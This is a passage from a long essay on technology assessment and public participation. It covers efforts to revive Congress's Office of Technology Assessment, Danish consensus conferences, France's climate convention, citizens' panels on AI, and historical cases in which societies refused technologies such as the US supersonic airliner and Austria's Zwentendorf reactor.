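Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen the Office by funding it. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left the money out. *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* (Center for Study of Responsive Law) reports that 34 representatives asked for the same sum again in the 2026 budget. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has taken over part of the Office's work. It published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019 and then set up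 a special office for them. In July 2026 a congressional commission on biotechnology offered members a draft bill to establish that office in law, according to the *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet* (NSCEB, 2026).

On 29 October 2026, four Democrats and a Republican introduced a bill to revive OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* describes the terms, several of which address old complaints about OTA. The new office would have to answer technical questions within 14 days. Its board would have to balance formal studies between the two parties' requests as far as practicable, and the director would publish a yearly count.

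The bill specifies no funding, and FedScoop noted in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* that Congress had only about two months left to pass it. If it fails, the sponsors can try again in January, when Democrats will control both houses. That may help, since most of the sponsors are Democrats, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) mention in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their committees' jurisdiction.

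Until then, members of Congress get much of their information about AI from the companies that make it. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes company-sponsored briefings as filling the gap, and reports that in 2025 Meta spent $26 million and Google $16.5 million on lobbying on all subjects. Bartlett complained about much the same problem, with scientists in the place of the companies.

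### What the experts left out

Winner distrusted technology assessment for a different reason. He compared it to the philosopher Leibniz's hope of settling every dispute by saying "Let us calculate". An analyst works out, for example, whether the harm from jet noise outweighs a town's benefit from having a central airport. Winner's 1977 warning about an elegant facade on unchanged arrangements covered such studies, which he thought came after the decision that mattered.

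The missile study is evidence against Winner, because it examined whether a proposed shield could work at all, and the analysts gave an unwelcome answer. But his warning applies less well to a shield that did not yet exist than to things already in place, such as motorways, where a study of the options usually starts from the existing roads.

Sclove objected that experts make choices about values and then present the result as neutral. For example, a study of a proposed dam might count the electricity and the jobs but not the village that the water will cover. Leaving out the village favors the dam before any calculation begins. In a later report, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, Sclove said that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had contributed to the misleading impression that policy analysis can be objective, and that OTA had never developed a way to draw on the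 informed views of laypeople.

Some former staff rejected the charge that citizens had no part, and one called it "outrageous". But another, Fred Wood, described the participants as organised stakeholder groups. The law also gave the public ten seats on an advisory council, but reserved them for people eminent in science or engineering or with similar qualifications. Oil companies and environmental charities can both give analysts information they need, but they have positions to defend, so they are less open to persuasion than a nurse or bus driver with no stake in the matter.

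### Sclove's design criteria

*Democracy and Technology* argues that citizens of a democracy should have a say in the basic structure of their society, and that technologies are part of that structure because they affect how people work, meet and govern themselves. Citizens should therefore have a say in the design of technologies, just as they do in making laws. The idea that technologies are part of society's basic structure is close to Winner's claim that technology is legislation.

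Sclove's opening example is Ibieca, a village in north-east Spain that got running water in the early 1970s. Families bought washing machines, and fewer women met at the village washbasin, where they had talked while they scrubbed. The pipes were an improvement, but the villagers had chosen them for the water without discussing how they would change social life. With some forethought, they could have had the pipes and kept a place to meet.

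To help people notice such effects in time, Sclove proposed nine provisional design criteria. He advised communities to avoid technologies that create authoritarian relations, make work meaningless or help one group dominate another. He favored technologies that let disadvantaged people take part in public life, support local self-reliance, are environmentally sustainable and can be altered later. He also wanted any harm to stay within the area whose voters chose the technology.

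The criterion about keeping harm local separates cases most clearly. Smoke from a coal-fired power station drifts over people who had no vote on the station, while the noise of a wind turbine mostly reaches people who had one on the turbine. But a town that buys its turbine from abroad does poorly on self-reliance, so the criteria can conflict, as can the features on Robin Clarke's list for soft technology. Sclove expected this and wanted citizens to debate and revise his criteria.

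A harder case is a town that holds a fair vote and chooses something that fails the criteria. Sclove gave priority to questions that affect democracy itself, arguing that people need a working democracy to decide anything else. Constitutions limit majorities for the same reason, but courts interpret constitutions, and it is much less clear who should decide whether a town's new shopping centre is undemocratic.

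### A consensus conference, step by step

Sclove looked to Denmark for a working procedure. Its parliament set up the Danish Board of Technology in 1986 to encourage public debate and give independent advice (Heierbacher, *The Danish Board of Technology*). American doctors were already holding "consensus conferences" to agree on the best treatment for a disease. The Danes borrowed the name and gave the doctors' role to lay people.

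1. Members of parliament could ask the Board for a conference several months before they had to deal with an issue. The encyclopedia entry *Consensus Conferences* explains that this lead time helped the citizens' conclusions arrive while they could still be of use.
2. The Board advertised for volunteers, who sent in a short letter about themselves. From these it chose between 12 and 16 people who differed in age, education, job and region, and who had no professional stake in the subject.
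3. The panel spent two weekends preparing. Its members read a background paper, discussed it with a neutral chair, and wrote the questions they wanted answered. They also had a say in which experts to invite.
4. The experts, who included critics of the technology and people from interest groups, answered these questions in public. The panel then cross-examined them.
5. The panel withdrew and wrote its report, often late into the night. Perko (2025), in *The Danish Consensus Conference*, stresses that the consensus does not come from a majority vote or from bargaining. The members keep talking until they have a text they can all accept.
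6. The experts could correct factual mistakes but not the conclusions. The panel then read out its report to an audience that included journalists and politicians, and the Board passed it to parliament.

The conference itself usually took three or four days. Participedia, an online collection of case studies, records that 13 citizens met at the Danish parliament from 29 October to 1 November 1993 to consider infertility. It also lists a conference of 14 on genetic testing in May 2002.

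The third step gives the panel most of its influence because its members ask their own questions. In the American system, the politicians who ordered a study chose its subject and specialists framed the questions. On infertility, a doctor might talk about success rates, while a panel member might ask what a clinic does for a couple after the third failure, or who will tell the child. Once the panel asks such a question in public, the expert has to respond.

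A panel of 15 is too small to represent a country. If one Dane in ten holds some view, a random group of 15 has about a one in five chance of including nobody who holds it (0.9 to the 15th power is 0.21). For a group of 40, the chance is about 1 in 70. The Danish panels were also not random, because people who answer an advertisement and give up several weekends are unusual. The panels' conclusions are better evidence of what thoughtful people think after hearing both sides than of what Danes in general think.

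Consensus protects minorities better than a vote does, because a member who disagrees can hold out. But the easiest way to satisfy her is often to make the wording vaguer, and politicians can then interpret it however they like. Researchers were also slow to look closely at what happened at the conferences. Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, noted that few of them had studied empirically how far a conference makes expertise more democratic.

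### What the Danish conferences changed

The first conference, in 1987, was about gene technology in industry and farming. Parliament afterwards decided not to fund research on animal genes in a national research programme. In a 1996 article, Sclove also credited the conferences of the late 1980s with influencing a Danish ban on irradiating food other than dry spices, and limits on the use of genetic tests by employers and insurers. All these decisions were about whether to use a technology, not just how, so Winner's warning does not apply to them.

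It is harder to know what parliament would have done without the panel. Denmark had passed one of the world's first laws on gene technology in 1986, a year before the conference, so its politicians were already cautious. The panel may have given them a reason to do what many of them already favoured. Sclove was also campaigning for Americans to copy the method.

In *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, Joss (1998) surveyed members of the Danish parliament by post, interviewed some of them at length, and used an opinion poll to find out whether the public had heard of the conferences. He concluded that lay participation supports parliament's own assessment but cannot replace it. The finding is modest, but Joss studied what legislators did with the reports, which is better evidence than organisers' testimony.

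The method spread to more than a dozen countries, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, but usually no parliament had asked for the advice. Sclove's Loka Institute helped run the first American panel in 1997, when 15 people in the Boston area considered telecommunications and democracy. David Guston, a political scientist who evaluated it, found hardly any effect on policy. The panel had prepared much as a Danish one would, but no one in Congress was expecting its report.

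Even in Denmark, the Board no longer has the official position that parliament gave it in 1986. Participedia lists it as a non-governmental foundation. It still organises citizens' panels, in Denmark and for European projects.

### A French convention and its 149 proposals

In 2019, after months of "yellow vest" protests set off by a fuel tax, President Emmanuel Macron tried lay judgement on a much larger scale by calling a Citizens' Convention for Climate. The organisers picked 150 people by lot, mostly by dialling random telephone numbers. They met for seven long weekends, questioned well over a hundred experts, and in June 2020 made 149 proposals for cutting France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent by 2030. Macron had promised to put their work to parliament or a referendum, or to enact it directly, "without a filter".

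In June 2020 President Emmanuel Macron immediately rejected three of the 149 proposals made by France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, including a lower speed limit of 110 km/h on motorways, and accepted the other 146. The accepted proposals included a moratorium on 5G mobile networks until someone had assessed their effects on health and the climate. That September he told a gathering of technology entrepreneurs that France would go ahead with 5G, and that he did not believe the "Amish model" could solve today's environmental problems. The auction of radio frequencies began two weeks later.

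The news site Reporterre calculated in early 2021 that the government had taken up only about a tenth of the proposals unchanged. Ministers gave a much higher figure because they included proposals they had weakened or only begun to act on. The members met again that February and gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals.

The convention did affect the climate law of 2021, which banned short domestic flights where a train could make the journey in two and a half hours. The members had proposed four hours. But the panel failed on the kind of question technology assessment is for. The government installed a new system before studying it, although the members had asked for the study to come first.

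### Information, a voice, a reply, a decision

A citizens' panel may have four features, and many have only one or two, but people who praise or dismiss panels often treat them as if they were all alike.

*Information* means members have time, balanced evidence and a chance to question experts. The Danish panels had a good deal of it, whereas respondents to a telephone poll have none.

*A voice* means that the panel's own words reach someone who can act on them. The Danish panels also had a voice, since their reports went to parliament. The Boston panel had almost no voice, though it had plenty of information.

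*A right to a reply* means that somebody has to answer the panel and give reasons. The Irish government promised to reply in parliament within four months to each report from its Convention on the Constitution, which met from 2012 to 2014 with 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chairman. The government often missed the deadline, but the convention's vote for same-sex marriage led to the referendum that legalised it in 2015. Since 2019, the German-speaking region of Belgium has gone further by requiring politicians to tell a citizens' panel what they will do with each recommendation, justify any refusal, and later report back.

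*A decision* means the panel's conclusion takes effect unless someone overturns it by a regular procedure. Criminal juries have had this power for centuries, and they often weigh expert evidence on subjects such as DNA. Governments have almost never given this power to a panel on new technology.

Information, a voice, a reply and a decision do not come in a fixed order. A referendum lets people make a decision even if they have no information. Macron's promise seemed to offer members a decision, but they got a voice and a partial reply, and much of their anger came from the difference. Organisers could avoid some of this anger by saying at the start which of the four they are offering.

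A panel's powers also depend on who sets the question. A panel that may only advise on how hospitals should introduce a system cannot recommend against introducing it, even if the health minister has promised to follow the panel's recommendations.

### Panels on AI

Companies ran the first well-known experiments with public judgement on AI. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with a non-profit called the Collective Intelligence Project on Collective Constitutional AI. A "constitution" is a list of principles that the company uses in training a model. About 1,000 Americans voted online on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, which overlapped by about half with the one Anthropic's staff had written.

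Then the researchers trained one small model on each constitution. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model with the public's principles showed less bias on nine kinds of social stereotype. Anthropic had no obligation to do anything further, but in March 2024 it made a small change to the constitution of its commercial models, adding a principle on respect for disability rights taken from this project. The participants gave their views with very little information, since they heard no experts and did not discuss the statements with one another.

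In May 2023, OpenAI announced ten grants of $100,000 for "democratic inputs to AI". Nearly a thousand teams from 113 countries applied. The ten winners tested ways of gathering public views, such as video discussions and online voting, and delivered mostly methods. OpenAI stated at the outset that the results would not bind it for the time being. In 2025 it asked about a thousand people in various countries how its models should behave and compared their answers with its own published rules. It alone decided which changes to make, adopting some and declining others.

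Universities and governments have organised more recent panels, which resemble the Danish ones more closely. The first panel in this table met in November 2025 and the other two in 2026.

| Panel | Who commissioned it | Who took part | Result | Who had to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' Assembly on AI, French-speaking Switzerland | EPFL AI Center, with the University of Geneva | 40 citizens, after a survey of 734 | 20 proposals | Nobody |
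| Data and AI Exchange, Edinburgh | GAIL, a University of Edinburgh AI laboratory | 99 people from government, the health service and other bodies | Advice on skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight | Nobody |
| European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience | European Commission | About 150 citizens of all 27 member states | 23 recommendations, some on AI and social media | The Commission says they will inform its work |

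The Swiss organisers, a research centre at the technical university in Lausanne, wanted to produce research and encourage informed public debate (EPFL AI Center, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence*, 2026). A panel like this can be excellent as research and still change nothing, because no authority asked for its proposals.

The Edinburgh event was a one-day meeting of professionals, which GAIL describes as a stakeholder assembly. This makes it closer to OTA's way of consulting than to a lay panel. Its main request to the British government was for a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

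The European panel has the most formal link to a government. Its members met three times over three months and handed their recommendations to a vice-president of the Commission in November 2026. But they also discussed a dozen other subjects, such as citizenship education and crisis preparedness, so they cannot have spent long on AI. The Commission had presented its own plan, the European Democracy Shield, a year earlier. The Brussels Times, in *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, reports that the recommendations will build on that plan.

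Ireland has more experience with citizens' assemblies than almost any other country, but it has not yet held one on AI. A parliamentary committee asked for one in December 2025 as one of 85 recommendations, according to Irish Legal News's *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*, and asked again in June 2026. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the committee's vice-chair, James Geoghegan, whose party is in the government. He was still proposing an assembly on 3 November, according to The Irish Times' *Fine Gael considers 'AI dividend tax credit' for businesses* (2026). In the nearly one year since the committee's first request, AI companies had released several generations of models.

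Campaigners also want panels at the international level. Citizens' Track on AI, a coalition that launched a white paper in Geneva in July 2026, is pressing for citizens to take part in the United Nations' talks on AI. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a worldwide citizens' assembly, independent of both AI companies and national governments, to decide how fast the most advanced systems should develop. Independence would make it hard for a sponsor to steer the assembly, but it would also mean that nobody had promised to follow its decisions. Companies that disliked them could carry on unless governments stepped in.

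The law scholar Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a more practical way to let a panel make a decision. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would serve for two years, after three months of training. They would choose three constitutions for AI models from a pool that companies, research groups and the public had submitted. A company could ignore all three, but then it could not sell its models to the federal government. The council would need no new power over private firms, because the government can already set conditions for what it buys.

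Frazier's council would choose among documents written by others and vetted by a federal agency. A member of the public could submit one only with 100,000 signatures. The council could say how a model should behave but not whether a welfare office should use one, which matters more in Winner's view. Still, its choice would be binding, unlike the conclusions of any AI panel held so far.

### Do panels lend legitimacy to choices already made?

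Critics of citizens' panels suspect that governments and companies use them to make people accept what the organisers have already decided. Some supporters encourage this suspicion. Kris Rose (2026), who works at IBM, argues in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that involving the public will "ease anxiety, and boost adoption". Although he also wants public concern to shape how AI develops, someone who has already decided that adoption should rise has answered the most important question before the panel meets.

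The charge fits a panel that reports after the decision or may discuss only the details, but not the Danish parliament's research programme, where the politicians still controlled the funding and then withheld part of it.

More recently, Taiwan changed its law after consulting citizens. In March 2024 its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, asking what to do about fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI to fake the faces of famous people. It then brought 447 volunteers together online to discuss remedies in small groups. They wanted platforms to verify who was paying for an advertisement and to share the victims' losses if they failed to do so. Parliament passed a law in July that contained versions of both proposals. The panel had an easier task than the French one, because the government was already looking for a way to act and few voters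 would oppose action against fraud. It probably still affected how the law was written, and it gave ministers an answer to platforms that opposed the rules.

Panels can also take legitimacy away. In 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate called *GM Nation?* before deciding whether farmers could grow genetically modified crops. People held more than 600 meetings and returned nearly 37,000 questionnaires, and over half of respondents said they never wanted to see the crops grown in Britain. Because anyone could take part, opponents were overrepresented, and the organisers held separate discussion groups partly to correct for this. Members of those groups were less hostile at first but became more doubtful as they learned more.

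In March 2004 the government announced that there was no scientific case for a general ban, and approved one variety of maize with conditions. The debate did not make this easier to accept, because newspapers could now report that ministers had asked the public and ignored the answer. Macron had a similar experience when some of the panel members he had invited became his best-informed critics. A panel gives its sponsor legitimacy only if its members are free to write their own conclusions, which may embarrass the sponsor.

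Bayer, the manufacturer, withdrew the maize within weeks, saying that the government's conditions had made it uneconomic, and British farmers never grew it commercially. The public influenced this outcome more as shoppers than as participants in the debate. British supermarkets had already removed genetically modified ingredients from their own-brand foods around 1999 because customers disliked them, so few farmers would have had a buyer for the crop.

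## Why most of the remedies gained little ground

British shoppers helped keep genetically modified crops out of the country's fields, so a society can reject a technology even after its government has approved it. Most of the critics' remedies had less effect. There are five general explanations: existing systems were already established, people liked the goods those systems supplied, the critics blamed a cause that people could not change, the remedies had too little backing, and groups that refuse a technology lose to rivals that adopt it. Each explanation leads to a prediction that can be tested against the trials.

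### Failing to work and failing to spread

The wheeled tool carrier failed because farmers who owned one disliked using it. The Amish rules on telephones and electricity have worked for their members for generations, but hardly any outsiders have adopted them. These are different kinds of failure and may have different causes.

| What people tried | Did it work where they tried it? | Did it spread? |
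|---|---|---|
| Wheeled tool carrier | No | No |
| Treadle pump | Yes | Yes, through a market that aid money helped to build |
| Danish wind co-operatives | Yes | The turbine did, but local ownership mostly did not |
| Hobbyists' personal computers | Yes | Yes, mostly as a consumer product |
| Amish rules on new devices | Yes, for members | Only as Amish families grew |
| Danish consensus conferences | Yes, with parliament listening | The method did, usually without a parliament |
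| Disconnecting a system to study it | Hardly anyone tried the whole method | No |

Nobody would call the treadle pump, the Danish turbine or the Brazilian water tank a failure if a manufacturer had launched it. Free software and the French street clubs for teenagers are hard to call failures too. But the critics also wanted people to control what they used, and that control seldom spread.

Dickson (1981), in *The Politics of Alternative Technology*, thought that established institutions were adopting only half of Schumacher's idea. By then the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had published papers in favour of appropriate technology. The World Bank wanted poor countries to get more food and power from local resources, and the American aircraft maker Grumman was producing solar heaters for India. All of them accepted that equipment should suit local conditions. Dickson thought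 they had dropped the other half, that producers and consumers should together decide what to make and how.

### Existing systems hold the ground

Winner argued in 1977 that existing systems already take up the space and resources. He also argued that someone who wanted a different technology for a different way of life would not know how to begin, because no body of knowledge exists for it.

A new design also starts at a cost disadvantage, even if it is better. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of research on technologies that societies held back from, a product normally gets cheaper in a fairly predictable way as people make more of it. Suppose each doubling of the total number made cuts the cost by a fifth, and the first machine of an established design cost $100. After about a thousand machines, the next one costs about $11. A new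 design that is 30 per cent cheaper at every stage starts at $70, and its makers have to build about 340 machines before the cost falls to $11. Somebody has to cover the losses on those machines.

If this was the main obstacle, the remedies should have done best where nothing stood in the way or where somebody paid for the early losses, and that is roughly what happened. Radburn's planners could separate footpaths from roads because they were building on farmland, while at Sunnyside the borough engineer made the same group keep to the street grid. The Brazilian tanks went to families without a reliable water supply. Danish taxpayers covered part of the price of the early turbines.

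Lack of technical knowledge is a weaker explanation. Real Life's *Appropriate Measures* describes how, in the early days of Schumacher's group, egg producers in Zambia wanted cartons made from waste paper. The smallest plant on the market had to make a million cartons a month to cover its costs, and Zambia needed a million a year. The group's engineers designed a reasonably priced machine with a fraction of that plant's output. They were easily able to build it, but no manufacturer had seen a reason to.

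Sometimes the knowledge already existed and people had forgotten it. Winner wrote in 1986 that the American groups' worst weakness was neglecting the history of technology. They could have looked for the point where a field went wrong, asked what the alternatives were and tried to recover one of them. The carpenter Christian Riisager did roughly this when he adapted a twenty-year-old Danish turbine.

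### The goods people wanted

Mumford's "magnificent bribe" could work only because people valued what they got. A simpler explanation, without the bribe, is that people looked at what the critics offered and preferred the car, the supermarket and the electric pump. Many poor people also had reason to be suspicious of simple equipment. Real Life mentions a worry that villagers would feel shut out of the modern life of rich countries.

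On this account, remedies should have spread if they gave people something they already wanted for less money or trouble, and stayed small if they required people to do without. The cases fit this quite well. Insulation, treadle pumps and personal computers spread widely. American interest in solar heaters weakened when oil became cheap, and many Bangladeshi farmers gave up treadle pumps as soon as they could afford diesel ones.

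Customer rejection does not explain what happened to institutions. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, and a new governor closed California's Office of Appropriate Technology.

What people buy is also weak evidence of what they would choose together. American students wanted money to give up TikTok alone but would have paid to have their whole college give it up. Stockholm's residents voted to keep a charge on driving after living with it for some months. In both cases, a researcher looking only at individual purchases would have misjudged what the public preferred.

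Winner also noticed that in North America and Europe, appropriate technology attracted mainly the middle class, the people whom modern industry arguably served best, which is awkward for this explanation. He saw a good deal of resentment behind their wish to be self-sufficient. They distrusted doctors, builders and electricity companies, were bored with what the shops sold, and felt under pressure at work. But they kept their jobs and went on buying. People can be discontented with the goods on offer and still prefer them to the available alternatives.

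### Causes out of reach

Winner thought the critics were partly to blame. He wrote in 1986 that their eloquence came with "a poverty of practice". They traced particular problems back to causes no one could campaign against, such as human aggression, the machine mentality or even the second law of thermodynamics. He found the same habit in the Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle, who complained in 1829 that people had grown mechanical in head and heart.

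Some of Winner's contemporaries saw the difficulty in their own work. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse wrote in 1969 that science and technology could serve freedom, but only after a historical break with the existing order. In 1972 Theodore Roszak, the historian who had popularised the word "counterculture", proposed a society of small self-sufficient communities, but added that he could think of forty reasons why none of his projects would succeed.

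Ricardo Navarro, who ran a centre for appropriate technology in El Salvador, took a similar position in a note printed with Dickson's essay. He argued that no technology is appropriate in a country whose economic system is inappropriate. Taken literally, this would mean changing the economy before choosing technology such as pumps, but Navarro approved of pilot projects in the meantime.

If the remedies gained little ground because the diagnoses behind them went too deep, the critics who blamed the most specific things should have inspired the most trials. Schumacher blamed the cost of equipping a workplace, and the organisation he helped to found is still running. Sclove blamed the public's lack of a say, and he found a Danish procedure that supplied one. Ellul blamed technique in every field of life and advised people to begin on their own. Aid agencies were already paying for equipment,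 however, which gave Schumacher an advantage unrelated to the depth of his diagnosis.

Mumford makes a cleaner comparison because he changed his mind about what was to blame. In the 1920s he and his friends blamed speculative builders for the way cities were growing, and they built Sunnyside and part of Radburn. By 1970 he blamed a worldview that went back to the pharaohs, and his practical advice was to withdraw from the technological system.

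A deep diagnosis may still be correct even if no remedy follows from it. Doctors could recognise diabetes long before they had insulin. This explanation is also little help in understanding the trials that did take place. The New Alchemists had fish ponds, windmills and tables of data, so a lack of practical work was not what ended their institute.

### Who would fight for it

The remedies usually had no authority, no money and no organised group with a stake in keeping them. If this is why they gained so little ground, the same procedure should do better with backing. The consensus conferences come close to testing this, since the Danish and Boston panels worked in much the same way but only the Danish ones had a parliament expecting their reports.

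The three kinds of backing are not equally useful. Money alone did little. The American wind programme outspent Denmark's many times over but produced no lasting design. Authority worked while it lasted, but it usually belonged to someone else. President Macron lent his authority to the French climate convention, then withdrew most of it.

Organised groups lasted longer. Danish turbine owners had an association and a monthly income from their machines, which gave them a reason to care about every change in the rules. Hollywood's writers could strike. The programmers who maintain free software have often had little money and no official position, but they use the programs themselves. The Amish have no campaign, but their church can ask all its members to agree.

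This argument could become circular, because it is easy to decide afterwards that whatever survived must have had strong supporters. The Danish owners are a fair case because anyone could have counted them before the vote on the rules. The Office of Technology Assessment is a fair opposite case because it had a budget and a good reputation but no voters who depended on it.

The American groups never seriously tried to build such a constituency, because they relied on demonstrations. Winner compares them to the founders of nineteenth-century utopian settlements such as New Harmony and Oneida, who thought people would copy a well-run community as readily as farmers copied an improved plough. Industry was also unlikely to campaign for them because, as Dickson pointed out, simple, labour-intensive equipment earns its sellers less than advanced machinery.

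### Rivals who adopt it

The American writer Andrew Bard Schmookler gave a stark version of the competition argument in *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984). Several tribes live in peace until one of them turns to conquest. Its neighbours may die out, submit, copy the aggressor or move somewhere remote. Whichever they do, the aggressor's way of life spreads, even though no other tribe wanted it.

Markets can have the same effect without violence. California's tomato harvester cost about $50,000 and saved roughly $6 a ton. If the machine lasts five years, it pays for itself on a farm that sells about 1,700 tons a year. Once enough large farms own one, the price of tomatoes falls. A small grower who still picks by hand may then lose money on a crop that used to support him.

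If rivals were the main obstacle, refusal should last only where rivals cannot reach the people who refuse. The tomato growers and the Danish co-operatives fit this pattern; the co-operatives could not keep up once a turbine cost millions. The Amish come close to Schmookler's tribe that moves away. They still sell to outsiders, but their low living costs and shared labour partly protect them, and other people defend the country they live in.

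Most of the other trials had no rival when they ended. Neither the Farallones Institute nor the Office of Technology Assessment closed because a competitor did the same work more efficiently. The competition argument applies much better to attempts to do without a powerful technology than to attempts to build, study or debate one, which is mostly what the critics' followers did.

Governments can also reduce what a rival gains by staying out of an agreement. In 1987 they agreed to roughly halve their use of CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and to stop trading in them with countries outside the treaty. A country that stayed out to profit from the others' restraint would have lost many of its customers. The treaty worked partly because chemical companies could supply substitutes, so countries gave up less than they would by refusing most other technologies.

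### The airliner that Congress stopped

Countries have sometimes refused a technology. In 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would build a supersonic airliner to compete with the Anglo-French Concorde. Boeing won the contract, the government paid most of the development cost, and airlines reserved delivery slots for more than a hundred aircraft.

In 1964 the government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City about eight times a day for six months, and roughly a quarter of the residents said they could never learn to live with the noise. The physicist William Shurcliff started a national campaign against sonic booms in 1967, and environmental groups joined him. Many economists thought the planned supersonic airliner would lose money, and Senator William Proxmire attacked the spending on it year after year. In March 1971 both houses of Congress voted to stop funding it,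 the Senate by 51 to 46. Boeing had not finished a prototype and could not afford to continue alone.

Supporters of the American supersonic transport had warned that foreign manufacturers would take the market. The competition turned out to be weak. Only 14 Concordes entered service, all with the British and French state airlines, and the Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year. Congress could not be sure in 1971 that its rivals would do so poorly, so its vote to stop funding the American plane is some evidence that fear of rivals does not always decide whether a project goes ahead.

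### The reactor that never started

Austria's parliament approved nuclear power in the 1960s, and construction of a plant at Zwentendorf on the Danube began in 1972. In 1976 the government began a campaign to teach people about the benefits of nuclear power, which set off a public argument and then large demonstrations. The plant was complete by 1978. PLAGE, an Austrian anti-nuclear group, recalls that the plant had every permit it needed and that the strongest argument for starting it was the money already spent.

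Chancellor Bruno Kreisky wanted the plant to open but did not want to decide without the support of the opposition People's Party. hdgö's *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant*, an account by Austria's museum of contemporary history, explains that he failed to win over enough of the party's members and called a referendum. The party then turned against the plant almost immediately. Kreisky's hint that he might resign if he lost gave its members another reason to campaign for a "no". On 5 November, 50.47 per cent voted against the plant, a margin of about 30,000 votes.

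Protest mattered, since without it there would probably have been no vote. The essay *Efficacy of AI Activism* argues that protesters have influenced several refusals of this kind. But the margin was so small that party rivalry could easily have changed the result too. Kreisky did not resign, and six months later his party won its largest ever share of the vote, so some of its voters had evidently supported him but opposed the reactor.

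At first, the decision could have been reversed. Parliament banned nuclear power that December, but the owners kept the plant and its 200 employees more or less ready until 1985, as Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf* recounts. The plant's website, in *After the referendum*, says the owners agreed to a "secret liquidation" in March 1985 and puts the total cost at 14 billion schillings, about a billion euros. Politicians kept discussing whether to start the plant until the Chernobyl disaster in 1986.

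Austria never opened its finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, which counts against the view that existing systems always survive opposition. But the plant had never supplied anyone, and rivers provided most of Austria's electricity, so no household lost anything it was used to. Sweden voted in 1980 to phase out its reactors, and parliament set a deadline of 2010. By then the country had closed two of its twelve reactors, and the others still supplied about two fifths of its electricity. Germany did shut down a large working nuclear system, but it took more than twenty years, with a Green party in government at the start and the end.

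### Did Japan give up the gun?

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, argued that Japan deliberately went back to the sword. After 1600 the Tokugawa shoguns, the country's military rulers, restricted gunmaking to a few towns and bought fewer and fewer guns. Perrin thought the warrior class disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a swordsman, and he offered Japan as proof that a society can give up a technology.

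Specialists on Japan found this too simple. The shoguns had ended more than a century of civil war, and armies at peace buy fewer weapons of any kind. Farmers also kept a great many guns, with official permission, to protect crops from boar and deer, as the historian David Howell showed in 2009. Japan limited who could own a gun and nearly stopped improving the weapon, but did not give it up.

The case still bears on the competition argument, because Japan's restraint lasted about as long as its isolation. For two centuries no foreign power seriously threatened the country, so its rulers could safely neglect firearms. American warships arrived in 1853, and within fifteen years Japanese armies were fighting one another with imported rifles.

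### What the refusals had in common

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the researcher Matthijs Maas, is the widest survey of such cases. It covers the physicist Edward Teller's plans for a bomb hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and most of the 30-odd nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. Maas listed about 160 candidates, many of which he had not yet analysed. He argues that people remember the weapons that states built, but forget the ones that stayed on paper or later assume those would never have worked.

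The reasons for the refusals in the survey vary widely. Some governments worried about the risks or wanted to keep a treaty. Others ran out of money or had officials who fought over who would be in charge. The survey also includes England's mechanical sawmills, which investors avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Cases like that are evidence against the idea that technology follows only its own requirements, but nobody in them weighed the technology and decided against it.

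AI Impacts has looked at fewer cases in more depth. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger investigated three from its table *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, which also has a longer list that nobody there has studied. The three are nuclear power, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and geoengineering, which means altering the climate on purpose to offset global warming. He found that social norms were most effective when regulators enforced them, and that scientists had the most influence early on. Climate scientists avoided research on geoengineering until the editor of a leading journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold.

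AI Impacts admits serious doubt about all three cases because the benefits would have gone to the public at large. A company that released a vaccine a month earlier might have saved thousands of lives without earning much more. If so, the people who held back gave up less than the totals suggest.

Neither survey can show which conditions make a refusal last, because both include only refusals that held. Both omit Sweden's phase-out, which collapsed. Comparing it with the Austrian vote suggests that the timing of the decision matters more than the size of the majority.

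| | Target | Moment | Who decided | Foreign rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US supersonic airliner | One item in the federal budget | Before a prototype flew | Congress | Two, both of which sold badly |
| Zwentendorf | One power plant | The day before start-up, in effect | The voters | Neighbours had reactors but took nothing from Austria |
| Guns in Japan | Gunmakers and gun owners | After decades of war | The shogun | None until the 1850s |
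| Swedish reactors | Twelve reactors | After several had begun supplying power | Voters, then parliament | No serious threat |

In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger gives a reason for acting early. Inventing something new takes capital, educated people, reliable courts and the prospect of profit, and few countries have all of these. Other countries can then copy the design, knowing that it works. Rules that stop an invention therefore have far fewer places to cover than rules that stop its spread. Maas adds that restraint is easier when one institution controls a project and when the project will earn nothing for many years. The supersonic airliner met both conditions.

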